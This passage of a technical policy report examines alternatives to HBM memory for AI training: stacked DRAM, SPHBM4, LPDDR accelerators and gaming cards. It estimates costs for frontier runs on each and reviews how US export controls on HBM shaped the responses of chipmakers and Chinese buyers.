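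Raptor could be useful for generating rollouts in reinforcement learning. Eight Raptor cards could hold the same 27 Llama rollouts as eight RTX 5090s and would need only about 0.3 milliseconds to read the weights and caches for each step. But if each of the 160 exchanges between cards took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.6 milliseconds to each step. The Raptor cards would then generate about 14,000 tokens per second, which is two to three times as fast as eight H100s but far below what their memory would allow.

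Other companies are working on similar designs. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to ship DRAM in 2027 for bonding to inference processors (Downing 2026, *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*). Cerebras plans to add stacked DRAM to its CS-6 wafer, Tom's Hardware reported from Hot Chips. That could reduce the load on the link to outside memory, which limits training on Cerebras's current systems.

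### China's proposal to use older processors

In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed bonding DRAM to processors made with older technology. He reportedly claimed that a 14-nanometre processor bonded to 18-nanometre DRAM could deliver 120 TFLOP/s at 2 TFLOP/s per watt and rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips. China can make both parts without the most advanced lithography machines.

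These claims are hard to accept for pretraining. A chip with 120 TFLOP/s has about an eighth of the H100's arithmetic speed, and more bandwidth wouldn't change that. The efficiency figure is also surprisingly high. An H100 does about 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt with 16-bit numbers, and the 7-nanometre A100 does about 0.8, so Wei may have counted operations on smaller numbers or left out part of the power. The proposal is more plausible for decode, where arithmetic speed matters less.

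Chinese engineers have shown that the bonding works on a much smaller scale. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) cites a Chinese test chip from 2020 that moved data between bonded DRAM and logic for 0.88 picojoules per bit, more than twice Raptor's figure but well below HBM4's. The chip provided 34 GB/s for each gigabit of memory, so 24 GB at that rate would provide about 6.5 TB/s. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) cites a later chip for recommendation systems, built by a group at Alibaba, that combined 55-nanometre logic with 25-nanometre DRAM and held 64 megabits (8 MB) per square millimetre. The Chinese memory maker YMTC has also mass-produced flash memory by bonding pairs of wafers since 2019. China therefore has much of the necessary experience, but nobody has published measurements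 from a large AI processor of the kind Wei described.

### SPHBM4 and stacked GDDR

Two other kinds of memory make it harder to say what counts as HBM. The first is SPHBM4 (Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory), whose standard the standards body JEDEC published in July 2026. It uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4, so a stack can have the same capacity, but it has a different base die. HBM4 has 2,048 data wires and delivers up to 2 TB/s, according to JEDEC (2025). SPHBM4 has 512 wires, each four times as fast, according to JEDEC's announcement. The wires can therefore be farther apart, so the stack can sit on the organic substrate (a resin-based board) that ordinary processors use, rather than on a silicon interposer.

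SPHBM4 would let an accelerator maker avoid CoWoS and similar packaging, as Shilov (2026) points out in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*. Its connections can also be longer, so more stacks may fit around one processor. 陳, in *為AI晶片降本解套！SPHBM4新標準正式發布*, gives a maximum of 64 GB and 2.9 TB/s per stack. One such stack would have more bandwidth than the usable total of Cadence's 36 LPDDR6 interfaces. The same article cites unnamed experts who expect SPHBM4 to help Chinese chipmakers, which have little access to advanced packaging. But those chipmakers would still need HBM4's DRAM dies, which CXMT can't yet make.

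The second is a stacked form of GDDR that Micron is reportedly developing. HotHardware's *Micron May Stack GDDR Like HBM* repeats a report from the Korean newspaper ETNews, which cites industry sources. Micron has not confirmed the report. According to ETNews, the company is aiming for about four layers and planned to begin testing the process in the second half of 2026, with samples possible in 2027.

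Stacked GDDR would help training more than its modest bandwidth suggests, because each card could hold more data. An RTX 5090 has sixteen 2 GB memory chips. If Nvidia replaced each chip with a stack of four, the card would have 128 GB, and 125 cards could hold the training state of a trillion-parameter model instead of 500. The developer could then use much less tensor parallelism. Heat and cost could still prevent Nvidia from stacking the chips, and the report doesn't establish how fast the stacks would be.

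### Which designs share HBM's manufacturing steps?

The special steps in making HBM are etching the vias, thinning and stacking the dies, and mounting the stack on an interposer. According to Tom's Hardware, in its tallest HBM4 stacks SK hynix thins the dies to about 50 microns, stacks them, and joins them all by heating the stack once. The other designs leave out some or all of these steps.

| Memory | Vias through the DRAM | DRAM layers | Connection to the processor |
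|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | yes | usually 12 or 16 | silicon interposer |
| SPHBM4 | yes | 4 to 16 | organic substrate |
| Samsung's proposed zHBM | yes | a full HBM stack | the stack sits directly on the processor |
| d-Matrix's Raptor | yes | 1 | bonded face to face |
| Micron's stacked GDDR | not known | about 4 | not known, probably a circuit board |
| LPDDR | no | 1 or several | usually a circuit board |

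Inspectors who watched only for interposers would miss both SPHBM4 and zHBM, but inspectors at the memory plants would detect them, because both need the same vias and stacking as other HBM. SPHBM4 stacks would be harder to track after they left the plant, since many more packaging companies can mount chips on organic substrates.

Raptor doesn't stack DRAM on DRAM, so a count of HBM stacks would miss it. But its DRAM has vias, which carry signals from the processor down to the rest of the card, and must be bonded to the processor. The joints are 36 microns apart, so they are probably small solder bumps like those in HBM. An inspector who watched the equipment for making vias and bonding dies could therefore find a Raptor production line, but would have to look beyond the three HBM makers. d-Matrix hasn't named its DRAM supplier, and Bhoja said the process was not especially advanced. Nanya's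 backing of PieceMakers also suggests that smaller DRAM makers could supply this kind of memory.

Some Chinese designs use hybrid bonding, which joins flat copper pads directly, without solder. Inspectors would gain little experience with it by watching today's HBM lines, because SK hynix doesn't expect to use it before HBM5. The market research firm Counterpoint expects HBM5 around 2029 or 2030. Makers of flash memory and image sensors already use hybrid bonding, so the equipment alone doesn't show that a factory makes AI chips.

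If Micron connects the layers of its stacked GDDR with vias, the production line would look much like one for HBM. But manufacturers can also stack dies by running thin wires from their edges, as they already do in many LPDDR packages. A rule against all stacked DRAM would therefore cover memory used in ordinary phones.

LPDDR is the hardest option to monitor this way, because a chip like Cadence's design needs no through-silicon vias or interposer, and its memory is made on the same production lines as phone memory.

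## What would a frontier training run cost without HBM?

A frontier training run on RTX 5090 gaming cards would take nearly five times as many chips as one on H100s, and about four times as much electricity and logic-wafer area. These multiples could more than double if a very large cluster ran inefficiently. The cards could cost between 40% less and 30% more than the H100s, depending on whose prices the developer pays, but the extra buildings and power supply would make the site as a whole more expensive. An accelerator that combined an H100-class processor with LPDDR would need only about 15% more chips, electricity and wafer area than H100s in pretraining, though nobody appears to have used such a chip for a large training run.

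### Two runs and five kinds of hardware

The smaller reference run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow. The larger uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the approximate total for Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in September 2026. Newer models have probably used more, but their developers haven't published figures. Both runs last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips is

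chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds).

For the smaller run on H100s at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 10²⁴ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶), or 292 chips. A run three times as large would need three times as many chips.

| | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Power | Processors per wafer | Price, with share of a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 40% | 700 W | 63 | $31,000 |
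| Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 40% | 1,400 W | 32 | $66,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 40% | 575 W | 70 | $8,600 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 15,000 | 40% | 23 kW | 1 | $0.4–2.5 million |
| LPDDR accelerator | 989.5 | 35% | 700 W | 63 | $31,000 |

The 5090's speed, power and die area (750 mm²) come from NVIDIA's specifications. The H100's die is slightly larger, at 814 mm². Blackwell Ultra's power and area (two dies of about 800 mm² each) are assumptions. The CS-3's speed is also an assumption, and its power figure is for the older CS-2.

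The LPDDR accelerator is the hypothetical H100-class processor described earlier, with 18 LPDDR6 interfaces and 288 GB of memory. Its lower bandwidth reduces utilisation from 40% to about 35%.

"Processors per wafer" is the number of whole dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer, without subtracting defective ones. Many flawed dies are still usable, because the 5090 uses only 170 of the 192 core clusters on its die.

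### Which prices?

Prices are the least certain inputs. Scher and colleagues put sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. The Chinese market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from SMM, mentions a September 2026 offer of 3.4 million yuan (about $500,000) for one H100 machine. Such machines normally hold eight GPUs, which would make the price $62,000 each, twice Scher and colleagues' figure. SMM cautions that one quote can't represent the market, and US export restrictions probably raise the price in China.

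The cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599 in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The table adds $2,000 for the card's share of a server, roughly what Sun and colleagues' price for a server of RTX 4090s implies.

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for Blackwell Ultra, which cloud companies rent out as the B300. One of them, Nebius, charges 2.1 times as much for it as for an H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Applying that ratio to the H100's purchase price gives an estimate of $66,000 for a Blackwell Ultra. Cerebras doesn't publish prices either, but OpenAI's January 2026 agreement with the company works out to about $0.4 million per system. The upper figure of $2.5 million is an assumption for a customer who buys only a few systems.

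### Results for the two runs

For 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days:

| | Chips | Chip power | Total energy | Hardware cost | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 292 | 0.20 MW | 1.0 GWh | $9 million | 5 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 116 | 0.16 MW | 0.8 GWh | $8 million | 4 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,381 | 0.79 MW | 3.8 GWh | $12 million | 20 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 20 | 0.44 MW | 1.4 GWh | $8–50 million | 20 |
| LPDDR accelerator | 337 | 0.24 MW | 1.1 GWh | $11 million | 5 |

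For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days:

| | Chips | Chip power | Total energy | Hardware cost | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 146,000 | 102 MW | 490 GWh | $4.6 billion | 2,300 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 58,000 | 81 MW | 390 GWh | $3.8 billion | 1,800 |
| RTX 5090 | 691,000 | 397 MW | 1,900 GWh | $5.9 billion | 9,900 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 9,600 | 222 MW | 710 GWh | $4–24 billion | 9,600 |
| LPDDR accelerator | 168,000 | 118 MW | 570 GWh | $5.3 billion | 2,700 |

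The energy column uses double the GPUs' power to cover the rest of the servers, the network and cooling. This gives 1.4 kilowatts per H100, slightly below the average at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. Epoch AI puts that site at 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or 1.6 kilowatts each. The CS-3's 23 kilowatts already cover the whole system, so the energy column adds only a third to that figure. This is why the Cerebras figure is 2.2 times that of the H100s in the power column but only 1.4 times in the energy column.

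A developer choosing today would compare the 5090 with Blackwell Ultra rather than the H100, and that gap is wider. Training on 5090s would take 12 times as many chips, nearly five times the power and 5.5 times as many wafers. The larger run would take about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

These totals include only arithmetic. As explained earlier, the larger run would exceed what the gaming cards' network and the Cerebras system's link to outside memory can currently handle efficiently.

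### Why gaming cards can be cheap but inefficient

The 5090 and the H100 have dies of nearly the same size, use closely related TSMC processes and draw similar amounts of power, but the H100 does almost five times as much of the arithmetic that training needs. Part of the 5090's die is for graphics work that training doesn't use, such as ray tracing, textures and video. Nvidia also makes the card run at half speed when it adds up products in 32 bits.

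A chip's design determines its power and area but not its price, which depends on what the customer will pay. At the rough price of $16,000 per wafer given earlier for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, a 5090 die costs about $230 to make. The card's sixteen GDDR7 chips add $320, based on the price of $20 each given in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026). The main silicon in a $6,600 card therefore costs about $550.

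Nvidia sells the same die to professionals in the RTX PRO 6000, at a much higher price. That card has 188 core clusters switched on instead of 170, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. It also has more memory and lacks the half-speed limit. Wccftech (2026) reported that its price had reached $13,250.

So when gaming cards offer cheaper arithmetic, it is mainly because Nvidia charges gamers less than it charges data centres. The saving depends on when each chip is bought. In 2025, 5090s at their list price of just under $2,000 each, plus the servers, would have cost about 60% as much as H100s with the same peak speed. With the November 2026 price for the 5090 and the Chinese quote for the H100, the figure is 65%. But if a developer could still buy H100s at the 2025 price, gaming cards at the 2026 price would cost 30% more.

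Rental prices allow a fairer comparison because they all include the owner's costs and profit. SMM reports that a Chinese platform rents 4090s for 1.92 yuan ($0.28) an hour, and that the highest rent for an H100 machine in the Yangtze River Delta is 85,000 yuan a month, or about $2.14 per GPU-hour. Per unit of peak 16-bit arithmetic, the 4090 is about 20% cheaper. Luo and colleagues calculated a much larger discount for their own 5090s.

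The next table applies various rental rates to the smaller run. The H100 rates range from the October 2026 transaction price, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), to Nebius's advertised rate. The higher B300 price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost |
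|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74–4.50 | 0.70 million | $1.9–3.2 million |
| B300 | $9.50–10.85 | 0.28 million | $2.6–3.0 million |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.89 | 1.4 million | $2.6 million |
| RTX 4090, in China | $0.28 | 4.2 million | $1.2 million |
| RTX 5090, owner's cost | $0.31 | 3.3 million | $1.0 million |

The largest run the MIRI draft would allow therefore costs between $1 million and about $3 million on any of this hardware. At that scale, a developer can easily afford an inefficient run.

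### The cost of the whole site

Electricity for a single run would cost little compared with the billions of dollars in hardware. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, power for the larger run would cost $190 million on 5090s and $49 million on H100s. Over five years of continuous use, electricity would cost about $3.5 billion on the 5090s and $0.9 billion on the H100s.

The equipment to deliver all that power and remove the heat costs much more. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If $31,000 of this paid for servers and $3,000 for the network, about $16,000 is left for the building, cooling and power supply, or roughly $10 million per megawatt. This split is approximate, partly because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own accelerators, which may cost less than H100s.

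| Larger run | H100s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $4.6 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Network | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Building, cooling and power supply | $2.0 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Total | about $7 billion | about $14 billion |

With gaming cards, the site would cost more than the computers in it. Even with the cards at list price, the total would be about $11 billion, over 50% more than with H100s. At the Chinese quote for H100s, gaming cards would still cost about 20% more overall. Gaming cards are therefore cheaper for a small cluster in a building that already has enough power, but probably not for a frontier run. The smaller run needs only about 1.6 megawatts, which an existing factory or data centre could supply.

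### Changing one assumption at a time

The following table shows how many RTX 5090s the larger run would take under different assumptions. When a row mentions only the 5090, the H100 keeps its original setting.

| Assumption | RTX 5090s | Multiple of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 691,000 | 4.7 |
| 5090 utilisation of 60% | 460,000 | 3.1 |
| 5090 utilisation of 15% | 1,840,000 | 13 |
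| 8-bit numbers for 72% of the arithmetic, on both | 442,000 | 4.7 |
| 4-bit numbers on the 5090, 8-bit on the H100, for the same share | 256,000 | 2.7 |
| No half-speed limit on the 5090 | 345,000 | 2.4 |
| 12% of the 5090s' time lost to failures | 785,000 | 5.4 |

**Utilisation** has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. Small clusters of gaming cards have achieved well over 40%. But when the Puro-2B group quadrupled its cluster from 24 cards to 96, each card's speed fell by 19%, bringing utilisation down to 59%. If every further quadrupling reduced speed by another 19%, utilisation would drop to about 15% at 691,000 cards. This extrapolation is crude. The group kept its batch the same size, while a frontier developer would use a larger one and lose less speed. On the other hand, a frontier model would have to be split across hundreds of cards, while the group's model fit on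 a few.

Older measurements show how much a shortage of memory can lengthen training. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) timed a few training steps on different GPUs and calculated how long full runs would take. Eight RTX 3090s, with 24 GB each, would need 30 days to train a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 4 days on eight H100s. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the times were 1,250 and 32 days. The H100's lead grew from about 8 times to 39 times, although its peak arithmetic speed is only 14 times the 3090's. Eight A6000s, workstation cards with 48 GB of GDDR memory each, would train the larger model in 264 days, about 8 times as long as the H100s, which is close to the difference in arithmetic speed. Newer software uses small memories much better, as the improvement on the 4090 since 2023 showed, but memory would similarly constrain the training of a frontier model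 on 5090s.

**Lower precision** reduces the number of chips but mostly leaves the ratio unchanged, because 8-bit numbers double the peak speed of both the 5090 and the H100. The 72% in the table is the share of arithmetic that Luo and colleagues did in 8 bits. At the 192 TFLOP/s per card they measured on 96 cards, the smaller run would take about 600 cards and the larger about 300,000. Both figures are less than half the original estimates, but their model was small and easy to divide. They also note that H100-generation chips keep 8-bit totals with only about 22 bits of effective precision, which may make the results less accurate.

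Four-bit numbers would help the 5090 more. NVIDIA lists the card's dense 4-bit speed as 1,676 TFLOP/s with 32-bit totals, eight times its 16-bit speed, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The gain in the table is less than eightfold because 28% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. Puro-2B's developers didn't use 4-bit numbers, so it is unclear whether a long run on these cards would work as well with them. Blackwell Ultra also has a 4-bit mode, so 4-bit training wouldn't let the 5090 catch up with current data-centre GPUs.

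Nvidia chose to impose the half-speed limit, so a state that ordered its own version of the die could leave it out. The RTX PRO 6000 is a rough guide to the result. The larger run would take about 287,000 of them, twice the number of H100s, and would use 1.7 times the chip power and 1.8 times the wafers. At $13,250 each, plus the same $2,000 per chip for the server, they would cost about $4.4 billion, slightly less than the H100s at their 2025 price.

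**The network** has little effect on the hardware cost, although it may greatly affect utilisation. The Puro-2B group gave each server of eight cards a single 400-gigabit connection, while H100 servers often have one for each GPU. At an assumed $3,000 per connection, including its share of the switches, the larger run's connections would cost $0.26 billion for the 5090s and $0.44 billion for the H100s. Four connections per server would raise the 5090s' network cost to about $1 billion. The 5090s would then cost 39% more than the H100s, up from 24% more with one connection per server.

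**Failures** would occur about every minute among 691,000 cards and every five minutes among 146,000 H100s, at the rate Sun and colleagues assumed. Neither cluster could stop and restart completely each time. The table uses the 12% loss from Douillard and colleagues' simulation, in which a failure stopped only the group of chips where it occurred. With the 42% loss they found for ordinary training, the run would need about 1.2 million cards. These figures assume that gaming cards are as reliable as data-centre GPUs. The smaller run would have a failure about every nine hours, which is easy to manage.

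Memory prices explain only part of the increase in card prices. The 5090 went from under $2,000 to at least $5,000 and then to about $6,600. In November 2026, after a small fall, it still cost 236% more than its list price, according to TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026). The card's memory costs only about $320, so even free memory would have prevented less than a tenth of the $4,600 rise. Scarcity is a more likely cause. TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Nvidia is reserving the 5090's dies for its professional cards, and reports that prices had approached $9,000. At that price, the 5090s for either run would cost about 1.7 times as much as H100s at their 2025 price.

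TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices rose by 35% in three months. Rents for HBM accelerators also rose during 2026, by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to a16z figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In the same figures, the rent for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card without HBM, rose by about 65%. A developer who switched from H200s or B200s to workstation cards would therefore have avoided some of the increase, but one who switched from H100s would not.

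The LPDDR accelerator's cost would depend more on memory prices because it has so much memory. TrendForce expected HBM to cost one to two times as much per gigabyte as server DDR5 at the end of 2026. If that holds and LPDDR costs about as much as server DDR5, 288 GB of LPDDR would cost 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as the H100's 80 GB of HBM. A designer could fit 144 GB instead, which would roughly halve the memory cost and still leave nearly twice the H100's capacity.

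If **reinforcement learning** took half of the H100s' chip-time, it would raise the LPDDR accelerator's penalty from 15% to about 50%, as estimated earlier. The 5090's position would hardly change.

### The penalty for each design

The ranges below are multiples of what the same run would take on H100s at 40% utilisation.

| | Chips | Energy | Logic wafers | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, smaller run | 4.7–6 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 0.6–1.6 |
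| RTX 5090, larger run | 4.7–13 | 4–10 | 4–11 | 0.6–3.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2–4 | 1.7–3.4 | 1.8–3.5 | 0.5–1.9 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | about 0.1 | 1.4–2.6 | 4–8 | 0.9–10 |
| LPDDR accelerator | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 |

For the 5090, the upper estimate for the smaller run uses the 41% network overhead estimated earlier for unmodified cards, compared with 15% for H100s. The upper estimate for the larger run assumes 15% utilisation. The RTX PRO 6000's larger memory makes it easier to divide a model, so its upper estimate assumes utilisation falls only to 20%. The highest energy figures are probably too high, because cards draw less power while they wait for data.

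The upper figures for the CS-3 use 22% utilisation, the rough estimate for the Cerebras-GPT runs. The table doesn't include the cost of the faster link the larger run would need. The LPDDR accelerator's lower figures assume 36 memory interfaces instead of 18, and its upper figures assume that half of the H100s' chip-time goes to reinforcement learning. Its cost range assumes that the accelerator costs the same as an H100.

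| | Measured | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | speed on 24 and 96 cards, with a 2-billion-parameter model | models that need dozens of cards, clusters of thousands, long-term failure rates |
| RTX PRO 6000 | peak speed, power and memory, from specifications | speed in any large training cluster |
| Cerebras CS-3 | scaling to 64 of the older CS-2s, and a run of 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | the newer system's dense speed, utilisation and price, and any run near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
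| LPDDR accelerator | nothing in large-scale training | everything |

The design with the smallest estimated penalty therefore has the least evidence behind it. The estimate for the smaller run on 5090s is the most reliable, because that run needs only about 14 times as many cards as the Puro-2B group used. The larger run needs about 7,000 times as many.

A government that could order its own chips would have little reason to copy the 5090, because LPDDR accelerators would need about a quarter as many logic wafers and roughly 560 megawatts less site power. But it would first have to design the chip and write the software, which could take years, while a buyer of graphics cards could start as soon as the cards arrived.

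## What have export controls on memory already shown?

US export controls on China are the nearest thing to a real test of whether chipmakers can do without HBM, but the test is incomplete. The controls have restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, and Chinese companies have responded mainly by finding more of it. Their response shows how much commercial chipmakers value HBM, but it doesn't show that training requires it, because the companies had built up large stocks and HBM costs little compared with the accelerators it goes into.

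### The rules in order

| Rule | What it measures | Limit | Effect on chips without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | arithmetic speed, in total and per mm² of die | 4,800, lower for dense chips | stopped the RTX 4090 |
| December 2024 | bandwidth per mm² of memory sold on its own | 2 GB/s per mm² | none |
| April 2025 | memory and link bandwidth of a finished chip | unpublished, reportedly 1,400 GB/s for memory | reportedly stopped a version of the RTX 5090 |
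| January 2026 | arithmetic speed and total DRAM bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | GDDR counts the same as HBM |

The first three rules restricted sales. The fourth relaxed them for chips below its limits.

The US Commerce Department's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old arithmetic test with total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the rule also dropped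 the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The density test stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

A chip needs an export licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily lists a second tier, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 for most large data-centre chips. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the RTX 4090 along with the A100 and H100. Some gaming chips are exempt, but the 4090 performs 330 TFLOP/s with 16-bit accumulation, which gives it a TPP of 5,280, above the 4,800 threshold. The United States therefore restricted a card with GDDR memory more than a year before it controlled HBM, using a rule that does not measure memory.

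In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted HBM itself. The rule covers any DRAM package or stack that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, whether or not it follows an HBM standard. All HBM then in production exceeded this limit. An HBM3E stack delivers roughly 8 to 10 GB/s per square millimetre, while a GDDR7 chip delivers about 0.7. The agency limited bandwidth per unit area rather than total bandwidth so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The control reaches Samsung and SK hynix because they make HBM with American equipment.

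A licence exception lets some older HBM through on strict conditions, with an upper limit of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, incorrectly gives that limit as the threshold for the controls themselves. One of the exception's conditions is a small working example of the tracking that treaty proposals call for. If an exporter sends stacks to a packaging plant that isn't American or allied, the plant has to send the finished chips back, and the exporter has to count the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy or report it within 60 days. But companies do the counting themselves, and the exception doesn't apply to the HBM in current accelerators.

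In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, an HBM accelerator designed for that market, or any chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia's filing gives no numbers. The hardware site BenchLife, in a report repeated on TechPowerUp, put the limits at 1,400 GB/s for memory and 1,100 GB/s for links. That memory limit is hard to reconcile with the filing, because the H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s. The limit Nvidia worked to was probably closer to 1,400 GB/s, since the products it planned next came in just below that figure.

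In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license sales of Nvidia's H200. Officials now review an application case by case, instead of normally refusing it, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names as an example, falls just under both limits. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and the government takes a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Sellers must also certify that exports won't delay American orders. Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that Representative John Moolenaar argued the DRAM shortage would therefore limit the number of licences.

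This last rule counts all the DRAM a chip can reach, explicitly including GDDR. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment for bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic speed. The bandwidth limit still doesn't cover SRAM, so a Cerebras wafer would count as having almost no bandwidth. The arithmetic limit would rule the wafer out, because its TPP would be about 240,000 if its dense peak is 15 PFLOP/s.

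### How chip designers responded

Each time, Nvidia reduced whatever the newest rule measured and left the rest mostly alone.

| Chip for China | Memory | What Nvidia reduced | Value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | GDDR6X | TPP | about 4,700 | 4,800 |
| H20 | HBM3 | TPP | about 2,370 | 2,400 |
| RTX 5090 D | GDDR7 | TPP | about 4,750 | 4,800 |
| RTX PRO 6000D | GDDR7 | memory bandwidth | reportedly 1,398 GB/s | reportedly 1,400 GB/s |
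| RTX 5090 DD | GDDR7 | memory bandwidth | reportedly 1,344 GB/s | reportedly 1,400 GB/s |

The TPP values are calculated from Nvidia's specifications. The H20 shows how badly a rule can fit the activity it is meant to prevent. It has more memory bandwidth than an H100, which makes it very good at decode, but it does only 148 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, compared with 165 for the RTX 4090. The October 2023 rule stopped the RTX 4090, a gaming card, but allowed the H20, an HBM accelerator that is slower at the arithmetic needed for pretraining. However, the H20's larger memory and faster links make it much easier to use in a cluster.

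After the H20 lost its market, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Within weeks the company was reportedly planning a replacement with GDDR7. The Express Tribune (2025) carried a Reuters report that the new chip would cost $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20, partly because it was simpler to make. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition for China’s AI* (2025) reports that Nvidia had originally planned to use HBM in this chip.

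This is the clearest case of a company replacing HBM because of a rule, but it is weak evidence of which memory is better. With bandwidth capped at 1,400 GB/s, a designer has no reason to pay for HBM. A single HBM3E stack would nearly reach the cap but hold at most 36 GB, and GDDR7 can provide the same bandwidth with more capacity.

The cap would also have had little effect on buyers' pretraining. If Nvidia kept the new card below a TPP of 2,400, as it had done with the H20, the card could do up to 150 TFLOP/s. Its ridge point would be about 107 FLOP per byte, lower than a 5090's. The card would match the H20's arithmetic speed for about a third less money, but it would have slower links and be about 65% slower in decode.

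The same is true of the gaming card. 3DTested reported that Nvidia had stopped deliveries of the RTX 5090 D to China and was preparing a version with 24 GB of memory and 384 data wires, each running at 28 gigabits per second. That gives a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s, a quarter less than before. On a card with an ordinary 5090's arithmetic speed, the lower bandwidth would mean that the small operations between matrix multiplications add about 6% to the pretraining time instead of 5%. Losing a quarter of the memory would matter more, because the training state of a trillion-parameter model would need 667 cards instead of 500.

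### How Chinese companies responded

Chinese companies bought as much HBM as they could before they lost access to it. Washington signalled the control for nine months before issuing it, and in that time Huawei and Baidu bought about 6 million stacks from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers. The rule came out on 2 December 2024, but exporters didn't have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Huawei and other companies reportedly bought another 7 million Samsung stacks in that month.

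AI Frontiers calculates that these 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each, if no chips fail in packaging. With the 70% success rate the same article uses for Chinese-made HBM, the total falls to about 1.1 million. Even at that rate, the last month's purchases alone would be enough for about 600,000. A 910C does roughly 80% as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so these 600,000 could form three clusters, each large enough to train a model on Grok 4's scale in 100 days, if Huawei had enough processors to go with the memory.

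Some buyers also used a gap in the rule. The December 2024 control applies to HBM sold on its own. Once a packaging firm joins the memory to a processor, the combined chip is instead subject to the limits on arithmetic speed, and a very simple processor falls far below them. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to such processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it after delivery. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes this has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. This evidence is indirect, and the incentive to smuggle HBM remains.

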